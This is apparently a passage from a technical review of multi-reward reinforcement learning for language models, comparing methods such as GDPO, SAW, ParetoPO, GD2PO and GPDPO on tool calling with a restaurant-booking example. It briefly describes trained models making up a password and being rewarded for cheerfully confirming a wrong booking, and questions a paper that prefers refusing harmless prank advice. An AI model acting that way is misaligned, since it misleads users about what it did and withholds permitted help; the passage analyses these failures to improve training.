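With equal weights and GDPO, conditioning raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. This matches the developers' priority of accuracy over length, and the model now did better than before training. Across all five benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.4% and overlong responses from 0.2% to 4.9%. The AIME gain is less certain than it looks, because the test has only 30 problems and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between training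 runs.

Liu, Dong and colleagues also say that the weights behave more predictably once the length reward is conditioned. The GRPO results support this, since accuracy and the share of overlong responses both rose steadily as the length weight fell. Under GDPO, however, lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.75 raised overlong responses from 12.3% to 31.9%, and further reductions had almost no effect, so none of the tested weights gave an intermediate rate such as 20%.

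The same team also used the conditioned length reward for coding, together with a reward for the share of tests passed. They then added an unconditioned reward for code that runs without errors, even if its answers are wrong. Under GDPO, errors became rarer on all four benchmarks, but the share of tests passed fell by 0.2 to 3.3 points on each. Under GRPO, the share of tests passed rose on three of the four, so the results do not show that an unconditioned reward must reduce correctness.

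None of these runs used a preference reward, but the rule can be applied to the four-response example by giving the preference reward only to correct calls. The preference rewards become 0.2 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C and D. GDPO normalises them to +0.30, +1.51, −0.90 and −0.90, then adds the correctness advantages, which are +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. The table shows the totals before GDPO's batch step, both for these rewards and for the same preferences on a scale with a different starting point.

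| Rollout | No condition | Conditioned | Conditioned, scores lowered by 1 | Conditioned, scores raised by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right call, curt message | −0.18 | +1.30 | −0.26 | +1.98 |
| B: right call, better message | +0.61 | +2.51 | +0.30 | +2.02 |
| C: wrong call, well-liked message | +0.57 | −1.90 | −0.02 | −2.00 |
| D: wrong call, average message | −1.00 | −1.90 | −0.02 | −2.00 |

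On the original scale, conditioning does what the developer wants. Training reinforces both correct calls, and it reinforces the one with the better message more strongly. C no longer earns a reward for its appealing message, and it is treated the same as D because neither message counts.

The last two columns show a difficulty specific to learned preference rewards. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, but a conditioned reward gives 0 for a wrong call, so its effect depends on where the other scores lie relative to 0. If good responses have negative scores, the 0 rewards getting the call wrong, and A ends up below both wrong calls. If all scores are near 10, the preference reward nearly duplicates the correctness reward, and A and B are nearly equal despite their different messages. A length reward of 0 or 1 can't cause either problem. A developer using a learned reward would first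 have to convert its scores to a fixed range or deliberately choose the value assigned to a wrong call.

The choice of threshold $t$ also matters. ToolRL's correctness reward gives 1.8 to the three-argument booking for the wrong day. If $t$ is 1.5, a pleasant message about that booking gets its full preference reward. If $t$ is 3, only perfect calls qualify, and a weak model may rarely receive a preference reward early in training.

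### When the condition removes the wrong signal

If every call in a group is wrong, a conditioned preference reward is 0 for all of them and has no effect on the update. That is often acceptable, because polishing messages about failed bookings isn't a priority. But some of those messages may admit the failure while others claim success. If correctness depends on whether the booking exists, the condition removes any reward for the honest message when honesty is most useful.

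Asking for missing information creates a worse problem. Suppose four rollouts respond to the earlier request that gave no time. One asks for the time, two book 8 p.m., and one books 7 p.m., which happens to match the reference call. Their ToolRL scores are −3, 2, 2 and 3. Suppose also that people who noticed the missing time would give the question a preference score of 0.9 and each of the three guesses 0.3.

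| Rollout | GDPO total, no condition | GDPO total, preference paid only for a perfect call |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the time | +0.03 | −2.28 |
| Books 8 p.m. (two rollouts) | −0.15 each | −0.15 each |
| Books 7 p.m. by luck | +0.28 | +2.58 |

The preference reward makes up for most of the fault in the tool score unless it is conditioned on that score. With the condition, training strongly encourages a lucky guess and strongly discourages the question. Because a low tool score then blocks the preference reward, the conditioned reward is only as good as the reference answers. The remedy is to count justified questions and refusals as correct before applying the condition.

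### Weights that follow the spread of the rewards

Instead of choosing a fixed weight, a developer can let the software adjust it. He and colleagues call their method Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting, or SAW. It uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a reward divided by its mean, measured over the whole batch:

$$\mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k + \delta} \qquad\qquad \omega_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l}$$

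Here $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\omega_k$ is the weight of reward $k$. GRPO applies the weights to the rewards before adding them. GDPO multiplies the weights by the number of rewards, so that they average 1, and then applies them to the normalised advantages. The idea is that the model has little left to learn from a reward with a low coefficient of variation, because most responses already earn about the same. If only 5% of responses have the right format, a format reward of 0 or 1 has a coefficient of about 4.4. If 95% do, the coefficient is about 0.23. Weight therefore shifts away from the format reward as the model learns the format.

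The formula needs a positive mean, so the software first subtracts the lowest possible reward. ToolRL's correctness reward then runs from 0 to 6 instead of −3 to 3. If the four responses in the earlier example were a whole batch, the coefficient would be 1 for correctness and 0.51 for preference. Their weights in GDPO would be 1.32 and 0.68, and the totals would be +0.53 for A, +1.06 for B, −0.26 for C and −1.32 for D. SAW would restore a sensible order without anyone choosing a weight.

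The tool-calling experiment combined correctness with format. He and colleagues compared SAW with equal weights and with a gradient-based method by Lu and colleagues, which is much slower. These are the overall accuracies on BFCL-v4:

| Model and method | Equal weights | Gradient-based weights | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 32.55% | 33.41% | 33.53% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 33.82% | 33.93% | 34.02% |
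| 3B, GRPO | 36.27% | 35.60% | 36.35% |
| 3B, GDPO | 35.58% | 36.43% | 36.62% |

SAW is ahead in every row, but two of its gains over equal weights are tiny. The 0.08-point gain for GRPO on the larger model is about three cases in a test of 3,331. Even the largest gain, 1.04 points, is small compared with the differences that can arise between training runs. SAW had a clearer effect on speed, as the format reward reached its plateau sooner, while correctness developed much as it did without SAW.

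In the Reddit summarisation run, which combined scores for quality and conciseness, SAW raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.80 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. This run is closer to human preference, but the quality and conciseness scores each had known limits of 0 and 10, which a learned reward model usually lacks.

He and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficient of variation depends on where a scale starts, and suggest subtracting the lowest score in the batch when the true minimum is unknown. In the four-response example, this would subtract 0.2 from every preference score, which leaves people's preferences unchanged but raises the coefficient from 0.51 to 0.85. The totals for A, B, C and D would become 0, +0.72, +0.36 and −1.08, so training would again encourage the wrong call C and neither encourage nor discourage the correct call A.

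SAW also gives little weight to a reward the model has nearly mastered, which is risky for tool calls. If 95% of calls are perfect and the rest earn the minimum, correctness has a coefficient of only 0.23. If the coefficient for preference is still 0.51, preference gets more than twice the weight of correctness, and the last faulty bookings become the hardest to remove. A developer can counter this by multiplying SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but has to choose those priorities by hand.

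### Weights that follow the gradients

The gradient-based method of Lu and colleagues asks a more direct question about each reward, namely whether improving it would also improve the others. It computes a separate gradient $\nabla J_i$ for each reward, which is the direction in which the model's weights would have to change to raise that reward. It then updates the reward weights:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{\eta I_k/\mu}} \qquad\qquad I_i = \nabla J_i \cdot \sum_k \nabla J_k$$

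The constants $\eta$ and $\mu$ control how quickly the weights change. $I_i$ is large when the gradient of reward $i$ is long and points in roughly the same direction as the others. Once the model has mastered a reward, its gradient is short, so that reward loses weight relative to the rest.

Lu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with three rule-based rewards of 0 or 1, for a correct answer, a concise response and clearly laid-out reasoning. The weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2, while the weight on accuracy kept growing. With GRPO, the gradient-based method matched the best fixed weights on accuracy, at 83.6%, and its responses averaged 650 tokens, compared with at least 831 for fixed weights. With RLOO, another training algorithm, its accuracy was one point below the best fixed weights. These figures are averages over the non-dominated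 checkpoints of each run, so they reflect the course of training more than the performance of any finished model.

With GRPO, the method also reached those checkpoints in fewer steps, 62.6 on average instead of 71.5. But when He and colleagues ran it on tool calling with two rewards, each step took about two and a half times as long as with ordinary GRPO for the smaller model and nearly three times as long for the larger, while SAW added less than 3% to the time per step.

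A learned preference reward would again raise a question of scale. In REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm that Lu and colleagues used, doubling a reward doubles its gradient. Since $I_i$ includes the squared length of that gradient, a preference score would gain weight merely from being in larger units. Three rewards of 0 or 1 could not reveal this problem because they share the same scale.

Their other method keeps the developer's reward weights and tracks progress on the Pareto front by measuring the hypervolume. For two rewards, this is the area covered by every pair of scores that at least one checkpoint matches or beats. If a new checkpoint enlarges that area, the method multiplies every reward in the next step by up to 2. If not, it multiplies them by 0.5.

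Applying the same multiplier to all the rewards doesn't change the balance between them. In the standard form of GRPO it should have almost no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation removes any common factor. The published GRPO results are consistent with this. The method was better on all three measures with one set of weights, less accurate with another, and produced longer and slightly less clear responses with the third. REINFORCE doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the multiplier changes the size of the update. There, the method improved all three measures with two of the three sets of weights.

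### Ranking responses instead of adding rewards

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, go further and, in the second of two training stages, largely replace the sum with a ranking. Their method, ParetoPO, combines a reward for a correct final answer with an auxiliary reward for using few tool calls:

$$r_{\text{tool}} = e^{-\alpha\,|N_{\text{call}} - N_{\text{optimal}}|}$$

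$N_{\text{optimal}}$ is the fewest calls in any successful attempt at the task so far, and $\alpha$ sets the severity of the penalty. The tools are a Python interpreter for mathematics and a search system for questions. Neither reward checks the arguments of a call or measures human preference.

The first stage uses the hypervolume multiplier of Lu and colleagues, smoothed over several steps so that one lucky result has less effect. It trains with GRPO, so the common factor should cancel here too. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, replacing this dynamic weighting with fixed weights lowered accuracy only from 80.0% to 79.1% and did not change the number of tool calls.

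The second stage sorts the rollouts for each prompt by Pareto dominance. Rank 1 contains every rollout that no other rollout dominates, rank 2 contains those that only rank-1 rollouts dominate, and so on. The advantage of a rollout in rank $\rho$ is

$$A_i = N_{\text{rank}} - \rho + 1 + \beta\,(\hat{r}_i - 0.5)$$

where $N_{\text{rank}}$ is the number of ranks and $\hat{r}_i$ is the rollout's weighted sum, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within its rank. Because $\beta$ is at most 1, the developer's weights can reorder rollouts within a rank but can't lift one above a better rank. Removing the ranking lowered MATH500 accuracy from 80.0% to 77.0%, a larger loss than removing the dynamic weights.

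In the main comparison, a ParetoPO model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 80.0% of MATH500 with 0.9 tool calls per problem. The same base model trained with GRPO for accuracy alone solved 77.8% with 2.1 calls. Li, Qian and colleagues suggest that unnecessary calls add noise and make it harder for training to identify which steps helped. If so, higher accuracy and fewer calls would largely go together, at least for a model that makes many unnecessary calls at the start.

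They also varied the weights on accuracy and economy:

| Weights on accuracy and economy | MATH500 accuracy | Tool calls | Natural Questions accuracy | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 71.5% | 0.6 | 41.3% | 0.6 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 78.2% | 0.8 | 47.5% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 79.2% | 0.9 | 47.6% | 0.8 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 80.0% | 0.9 | 48.0% | 0.9 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 78.7% | 1.1 | 47.6% | 1.0 |

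Up to an accuracy weight of 0.6, the model gains accuracy by using more calls, as expected in a real trade-off. The last row gives accuracy more weight than the row above it, but the model does worse on both measures and both tests. Increasing the weight on accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily make the model more accurate.

Li, Qian and colleagues also plot a front between accuracy and tool efficiency for models with 7 billion parameters. ParetoPO's front is broader and smoother than those of the other methods. However, each point is a checkpoint from a different stage of training, so the curve shows how accuracy and efficiency changed during a run, not the best accuracy available at each level of efficiency.

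Pareto ranking suits these two rewards unusually well. By definition, a successful attempt with the fewest calls has the maximum score on both, so it dominates every attempt that falls short on either. When the group contains such an attempt, no inaccurate attempt can reach rank 1. This guarantee doesn't hold with a preference reward. In the four-response example, B dominates A, and C dominates D, but neither B nor C dominates the other. B and C therefore share rank 1, while A gets rank 2, even though A's call is correct and C's is not. With $\beta$ at 0.5 and any reasonable weights, subtracting the group average gives −0.25 for A, +0.75 for B, +0.25 for C and −0.75 for D. No choice of weights can put A above C. A developer who wants to put correctness first would need to build that priority into the ranking, for example by ranking all correct calls above incorrect ones before comparing messages.

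### Treating each objective separately

Mao and colleagues are the only team in this group to train on feedback from real users. Their method, Multi-Marginal Preference Optimization (MMPO), trains a language model to pick out and explain technical terms on a shopping site's product pages, a task that involves no tool calls. Users can click on a term and give its explanation a like or a dislike. The training combined five rewards, for completeness, accuracy, coverage, finding new terms and user interest. The user-interest reward drew on three months of clicks, likes and dislikes.

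The method makes three changes, starting with the rewards. Popular products such as smartphones collect far more clicks than obscure ones, so the method corrects the feedback for how often people had seen each term. It also changes the reward model's inputs so that similar terms get similar scores, which gives the language model some guidance about terms that nobody has clicked. Ordinary GRPO training reached a completeness of 59.6% with this smoothing and 3.5% without it.

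The second step of MMPO deals with conflicting gradients by ordering the objectives by priority and building a set of perpendicular directions from their gradients in that order. Suppose accuracy has priority and its gradient is (1, 0), while the user-interest gradient is (−0.5, 1). Their sum is (0.5, 1), so adding the user-interest gradient cancels half of the progress on accuracy. Removing the part of the user-interest gradient that lies along the accuracy direction leaves (0, 1), and the sum becomes (1, 1).

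But the published formulas leave the summed gradient unchanged, so they do not remove the conflicting part. They convert the sum into coordinates along the new directions and then back again, which has no effect because the sum already lies in the space those directions span. Unless the software does more than the formulas describe, this step only prepares for the next one. In the team's tests, adding the step to GRPO raised completeness from 59.6% to 63.6% and lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 61.2%.

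The third step limits the size of an update along each direction. The software creates three versions of the prompt, with added instructions that stress completeness, accuracy or coverage, and computes the gradient for each. The lowest and highest of the three coordinates along a direction become the limits. If these are 0.2 and 0.6, an update of 1.4 is reduced to 0.6. Adding this step to GRPO raised completeness to 90.2% and accuracy to 72.8%, so it accounts for most of the method's benefit.

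In a two-week test on a tenth of the site's traffic, orders were 3.1% higher and conversation turns 2.5% higher than with DeepSeek-V3. Because DeepSeek-V3 is a different model, the comparison can't show how much MMPO contributed. The reported measures also leave out likes and dislikes, although both were part of the reward.

Mao and colleagues tested tool calling separately, with rewards for accuracy, format and length but not user feedback. MMPO had the highest average accuracy on all four models. On the two Qwen3 models, it led the better of GRPO and GDPO by less than half a percentage point. On the two DeepSeek models, which GRPO and GDPO had failed to improve, MMPO raised accuracy from 33.8% to 42.7% and from 9.4% to 20.7%. The team did not test which part of MMPO produced these gains.

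The clamping step might carry over most directly to a tool-using agent with a learned preference reward. In the shopping task, all three sets of instructions that define the limits concern the quality of the output, not what users clicked or liked, so user interest can influence the model only within bounds set by the other objectives. A booking agent could use instructions such as "copy the date exactly as the user gave it" for the same purpose. These limits would not depend directly on the zero point of the preference scores, but they would rely on the model's existing ability to follow such instructions, which a small model may lack.

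## Should training discard responses on which the rewards disagree?

Reweighting, conditioned rewards and Pareto ranking all keep every rollout and change how much it counts. GD2PO (Group-Dynamic reward-Decoupled Policy Optimization) instead discards some rollouts. Liu, Liu and colleagues argue that training should use only the rollouts on which the rewards agree, because opposing advantages can cancel when they are added.

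The idea comes from DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips any prompt whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect. Such a prompt provides no training signal. But a rollout on which the rewards disagree usually has a nonzero total, so discarding it loses information.

### How the filter works

Like GDPO, GD2PO computes a separate advantage for each reward. It applies one of two rules before adding the advantages. The sign rule drops every rollout whose advantages have opposite signs, and treats an advantage of zero as neutral.

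The alternative is a rule based on a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which measures how much of the signal survives the addition:

$$\mathrm{SNR}_i = \frac{\left|\sum_k w_k A_i^k\right|}{\sum_k \left|w_k A_i^k\right| + \epsilon}$$

Here $A_i^k$ is the advantage of rollout $i$ on reward $k$, $w_k$ is the weight of that reward, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The ratio is about 1 when all the advantages have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely. GD2PO keeps a rollout only if its ratio exceeds a threshold $\tau$. When two equally weighted rewards disagree, a threshold of 0.5 keeps the rollout only if one advantage is more than three times the other in magnitude, and a threshold of 0.8 only if it is more than nine times the other.

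The next table applies both rules to the four restaurant responses, with the GDPO advantages from the earlier example.

| Rollout | Correctness | Preference | GDPO total | SNR | Sign rule | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right call, curt message | +1.00 | −1.18 | −0.18 | 0.08 | Drop | Drop |
| B: right call, better message | +1.00 | −0.39 | +0.61 | 0.44 | Drop | Drop |
| C: wrong call, well-liked message | −1.00 | +1.57 | +0.57 | 0.22 | Drop | Drop |
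| D: wrong call, average message | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | Keep | Keep |

The filter keeps only D, because D's preference advantage is exactly zero. Training on this prompt can therefore only make D less likely. The filter prevents GDPO's worst error, reinforcing C, but it also prevents GDPO from reinforcing B, the response a developer would most want to make more likely.

Under the SNR rule, a developer can keep B by setting the threshold to 0.4 or by giving correctness a larger weight. At a correctness weight of 5, the ratios of A, B and C rise to 0.62, 0.85 and 0.52, so all three pass a threshold of 0.5. Training then encourages the two correct calls and discourages the two wrong ones. The sign rule does not depend on the size of the weights, so it would discard the same three rollouts even if correctness had a hundred times the weight of preference.

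GD2PO then multiplies every update from a prompt by the share of its rollouts that the filter kept, here one quarter. Liu, Liu and colleagues justify this with a simplified calculation that treats the kept rollouts as independent and equally informative. Under those assumptions, the ratio of the expected update to its random variation grows with the square root of the number of rollouts kept, so an update based on one rollout is less reliable than one based on four. The calculation supports some caution about updates based on few rollouts, but not this particular multiplier. The filter has already set three of the four contributions to zero, so multiplying by one quarter leaves the prompt with, on average, a sixteenth of the influence of a prompt that keeps all four.

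GDPO's batch normalisation comes after the filter. Without the filter, subtracting the batch mean changes nothing because the advantages already average zero, but the advantages that survive the filter may not. If the four responses were the whole batch, D's advantage would equal the mean, and subtracting the mean would remove the only remaining signal. In a batch of 512 prompts the shift should be much smaller, but it can still change the sign of an advantage close to zero.

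### Results on tool calling

Liu, Liu and colleagues trained three models on the ToolRL examples, sampling four rollouts per prompt and weighting the rewards equally. One set of runs combined tool correctness with an auxiliary reward for longer reasoning, which reached its maximum at 512 words. Another set added the format reward. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of API-Bank accuracy over five runs.

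| Rewards | Model | Better of GRPO and GDPO | GD2PO, sign rule | GD2PO, SNR rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, length | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 51.46% ± 3.24 | 52.96% ± 3.95 | 52.36% ± 3.16 |
| Same | Qwen2.5 3B | 61.57% ± 1.96 | 62.88% ± 1.56 | 62.35% ± 1.99 |
| Same | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.05% ± 3.06 | 58.79% ± 4.95 | 58.79% ± 5.05 |
| Correctness, format, length | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 55.34% ± 2.63 | 54.47% ± 3.12 | 56.01% ± 2.24 |
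| Same | Qwen2.5 3B | 60.50% ± 3.11 | 60.80% ± 2.56 | 60.97% ± 1.37 |
| Same | Llama 3.1 8B | 60.70% ± 2.01 | 61.37% ± 1.42 | 62.75% ± 2.95 |

With two rewards, the sign rule gained 1.3 to 1.7 points over the better of the two older methods, while individual methods' results varied by 1.0 to 6.4 points between runs. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose results varied least, the standard error of the difference between two five-run averages is about 1.1 points, so a gain of 1.3 could easily be due to chance. GD2PO is ahead in eleven of the table's twelve comparisons, which is more persuasive than any single gap. The comparisons share baselines and training data, so they are not independent, but together they suggest a small benefit.

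The sign rule did better with two rewards and the SNR rule with three. Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest that mild disagreement becomes common as rewards are added, and a simple calculation supports this. If rewards were independent and equally likely to be above or below average, two rewards would have the same sign on half of all rollouts, and all three would on only a quarter.

Another experiment tested whether rollouts with more conflict are worse training material. For each prompt, the team ranked the rollouts by SNR and trained the 3-billion-parameter model on only the top half or only the bottom half. Accuracy was 61.8% with the top half, 60.7% with the bottom half and 61.6% with ordinary GDPO on all the rollouts. The order supports GD2PO, but training only on the rollouts with more conflict lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points compared with ordinary GDPO. This may be partly because many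 groups contained little conflict, so their bottom halves were not especially conflicted.

One of the paper's examples shows the kind of error that the filter may have helped to avoid. A user gave a username and an old password and asked for a new password, but the password tool required an authentication token that the model didn't yet have. The GRPO and GDPO models immediately tried to change the password and made up the new one. Both GD2PO models requested the token first. The team selected this example, so it doesn't show how often the models differed in this way.

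### Results on usefulness and harmlessness

GD2PO's preference runs involved no tool calls and used learned scores for usefulness and harmlessness. The table gives the average of the two scores over three sets of test prompts.

| Model | GRPO | GDPO | GD2PO, sign rule | GD2PO, SNR rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.756 | 5.760 | 5.808 | 5.779 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.425 | 5.600 | 5.703 | 5.667 |

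Training with the sign rule gave higher usefulness and harmlessness scores than GDPO for both models on all three sets of prompts. But the reward models used in training also graded the responses, so the responses may be better, or they may just have more of the features that those reward models overrate.

Sampling eight rollouts per prompt instead of four reduced the sign rule's advantage over GDPO from 0.103 to 0.024. With eight, the Qwen model scored 5.722 under the sign rule and 5.698 under GDPO. GDPO with eight rollouts did almost as well as GD2PO with four. Filtering may be worth using because it takes less compute than doubling the number of rollouts, even if it adds little when a developer can run more rollouts.

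It is also unclear whether people would agree with Liu, Liu and colleagues about which responses are better. When prompted for pranks to play on a neighbour, the GDPO model generated a reply saying that any prank should be safe and harmless. The GD2PO model's reply advised against pranks altogether and suggested shovelling the neighbour's snow. The researchers present the second reply as better because it sets a clearer boundary. Someone who wanted a harmless joke might disagree, and the team did not ask any human judges.

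### Conflict fades in some tasks and persists in others

In the tool-calling runs, conflict was often concentrated in the early steps and then fell quickly, although for some models it lasted longer or peaked later. Adding the format reward raised the conflict ratio at the start. In the runs that rewarded usefulness and harmlessness, conflict persisted throughout training, which Liu, Liu and colleagues attribute to a lasting tension between the two aims.

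The type of score could explain part of this difference. Once every rollout in a group reasons for 512 words, they all earn the maximum length reward, so their length advantages are zero and the sign rule registers no conflict. Learned scores almost never tie, so two unrelated ones would produce opposite signs for about half of all rollouts at every stage, even if improving one never harmed the other. A persistent conflict ratio therefore doesn't prove a lasting trade-off.

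When tool correctness is combined with a learned preference reward, the filter will probably remain active as long as the rollouts differ in correctness. If all the calls in a group are equally correct, the filter does not change the preference signal.

### What the discarded responses contain

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, examined the rollouts that GD2PO discards. They trained Qwen3 1.7B with the sign rule, once with rewards for correctness and length and once with a format reward added. In the two-reward run, 23.2% of the 35,937 discarded rollouts contained exactly the reference calls, compared with 27.3% of 58,689 in the three-reward run.

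In the two-reward run, a perfect call can conflict with the length reward only when the reasoning before it is shorter than the group average. The filter therefore discarded correct calls that the model reached with less text, which many developers would consider good responses. Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the retained rollouts matched the reference, so their figures can't show that the filter removes correct calls more often than incorrect ones.

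Over 200 steps of 2,048 rollouts each, the filter discarded about 9% of rollouts when training used two rewards and 14% when it used three. Discarded correct calls made up about 2% and 4% of all rollouts, respectively. This limits how much the filter could have helped or harmed tool calling in these runs.

Xu and colleagues also object that the decision to keep or discard a response depends on which other rollouts happen to be in its group. When they kept a set of responses fixed and enlarged the comparison group from 4 to 64, the decision changed for 16.2% of the comparisons with two rewards and 27.1% with three. Replacing the other three members of a group of four changed the decision for 9.2% with two rewards and 15.9% with three.

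In the restaurant example, the sign rule discards B only because the group's average preference score is 0.5. If C's message had scored 0.1, the average would fall to 0.3, and training would keep and encourage B. Under the sign rule, then, a small change in the average can determine whether training keeps or discards a rollout. GDPO's advantages also depend on the group, but such a change usually alters them only slightly.

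### Recovering comparisons between pairs

A rollout that scores above the group average on some rewards and below it on others can still be clearly better than another rollout in the group. Xu and colleagues found that 88.4% of the discarded rollouts with two rewards, and 86.7% with three, either Pareto-dominated another rollout in their group or were dominated by one. Their method, Group Pareto-Dominance Policy Optimization (GPDPO), keeps GD2PO's filter but adds a loss that trains the model on these pairs.

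For each response $y$, the software computes how much more likely the response has become since the model generated it, averaged over its tokens:

$$u(y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \Big( \log p_{\text{new}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{old}}(y_t) \Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response. $p_{\text{new}}(y_t)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to token $y_t$ after the prompt and the earlier tokens, and $p_{\text{old}}(y_t)$ is the same probability under the version that wrote the rollouts. For every pair in which response $y_w$ dominates response $y_l$ and the filter has discarded at least one of them, the loss is

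$$\ell_{\text{pair}} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(y_w) - u(y_l))}}$$

This loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss for reward models. It falls when the model makes the dominating response more likely relative to the dominated one. If the filter has kept one member of the pair, the loss treats that response's likelihood as fixed and adjusts only the other's. GPDPO adds the average pair loss, multiplied by 0.1, to GD2PO's ordinary loss.

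The four-response example contains two such pairs, since B dominates A and C dominates D. The pair loss makes B more likely and A less likely. Since the filter kept D, the C–D pair affects only C, making it more likely. GPDPO recovers the two comparisons that the filter had lost, but it again makes C, the wrong call, more likely. Together with GD2PO's ordinary loss, which makes D less likely, it moves all four responses in the same directions as GDPO did. Pareto dominance does not rank B against C, the comparison that matters most to the person who wants a table.

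The experiments again used the ToolRL examples and API-Bank, with two Qwen3 models:

| Rewards | Model | GRPO | GDPO | GD2PO | GPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, length | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.47% | 60.97% | 62.48% | **64.99%** |
| Same | Qwen3 4B | 64.82% | 65.49% | 64.66% | **66.00%** |
| Correctness, format, length | Qwen3 1.7B | 59.80% | 61.14% | 62.48% | **63.32%** |
| Same | Qwen3 4B | 64.15% | 62.31% | 63.32% | **65.33%** |

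GPDPO is ahead in every row, but each figure comes from one evaluation of one training run. API-Bank has 597 questions here, so GPDPO leads the next best method by 15, 3, 5 and 7 questions. Results on this benchmark varied enough across the five runs of Liu, Liu and colleagues that the three smaller leads could be noise. Changing the multiplier on the pair loss from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 65.0% to 63.2%, which removes most of the largest lead.

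Most of the recovered pairs also provided little training signal about tool calls. In the two-reward GD2PO run, 56% of the dominance pairs involving a discarded rollout tied on correctness and differed only in reasoning length. Such pairs would be more useful if a preference reward replaced the length reward, because they would train the model to write the better of two messages about equally correct calls.

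Xu and colleagues also tried ranking the pairs by the sum of the rewards instead of by dominance. The smaller model's accuracy fell to 61.8%, below GD2PO's 62.5%. They conclude that the benefit comes from comparisons on which the rewards agree. A single run with correctness and length as the rewards is weak evidence for this. The sum also has an advantage in the restaurant example, where it ranks B above C.

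### Giving each part of a response its own signal

The table also provides an independent check on GD2PO, with mixed results. The filter did better than both older methods on the smaller Qwen3 model. On the larger model, it did worse than both when trained with two rewards, and worse than GRPO when trained with three.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in *AnchorCredit* when they adapted GD2PO to a different task. They trained a model to predict a product's packaged weight, its dimensions and whether it could be folded, with a separate reward for each. GD2PO did worse than GDPO on all three. On foldability, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 78.2%, compared with 88.3% for GDPO. Each figure comes from one trained model, and the team was promoting its own method, but the ten-point gap is much larger than the gains in the tool-calling papers.

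Li, Xie and colleagues blame the use of a single advantage for a whole response, because training then encourages or discourages a correct answer about foldability together with a wrong one about weight. AnchorCredit gives each answer its own advantage. It also gives each sentence of the reasoning the advantage of the answer that sentence seems to support, based on how strongly the model attends to the sentence while writing each answer.

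Adding this to GRPO cut the relative error on weight from 28.4% to 26.1% and raised foldability F1 from 90.0% to 91.7%, averaged over three training runs per method. In dialogue state tracking, a model records the details a user settles on in a conversation, which is similar to filling in the date and party size for a booking call. There, the share of cases with every detail correct rose from 75.3% to 81.3%, in one training run per method.

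The same idea would work for the restaurant responses, because the call and the message are separate pieces of text. Training could reinforce A's correct call and discourage its curt message without the two signals cancelling out. But the two parts are not independent. C's message is popular because it cheerfully confirms a booking, but the booking is wrong. Reinforcing that message on its own would teach the model to sound pleased regardless of what the tool did.

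Separating the final text into a call and a message would also leave the reasoning, which is harder to divide. When Li, Xie and colleagues credited only the answers and not the reasoning, the error on weight fell only from 30.9% to 30.8% in a single run. Nearly all of the benefit came from crediting the reasoning.

### When the disagreement is the lesson

Some prompts have no response that is best on every reward, so a model has to learn a compromise. Suppose a user asks how to remove a wasps' nest from a terrace, and four rollouts earn these invented scores out of 10:

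| Response | Usefulness | Harmlessness | GDPO total | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions, no warnings | 9 | 2 | −0.29 | 0.10 |
| Instructions with precautions | 7 | 6 | +0.46 | 0.71 |
| Advice to call a professional | 4 | 8 | +0.10 | 0.08 |
| Refusal | 2 | 9 | −0.27 | 0.12 |

GDPO most strongly reinforces the response that gives instructions with precautions, which is a sensible compromise. The sign rule discards all four responses. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the compromise response, but the main usefulness and harmlessness runs used 0.8, which would discard it too. None of the responses dominates another, so GPDPO has no pairs to learn from.

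This needn't contradict the gains that Liu, Liu and colleagues report on both scores. A model far from the Pareto front can improve a great deal by learning only from responses that are better than average on every reward. Such responses become rarer as the model approaches the front, so a strict filter would leave less to learn from. Their preference runs lasted 100 steps, which may have been too few to get near the front.

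Research on preference pairs offers evidence on both sides. In this research, two objectives conflict when they favour different responses in a pair, not when one response is mixed relative to its group. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) varied the proportion of conflicting pairs in the training data and reports that they pull the model in opposing directions and worsen the Pareto front.

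Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, found instead that avoiding conflicting pairs lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, though often by a small margin. Their method chooses which pairs to label, and for which objective, by estimating which labels would change the model most. They compared it with a version that avoided conflicting pairs and used the same number of labels on other pairs. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, 50% to 60% of the pairs the unrestricted method chose were conflicting.

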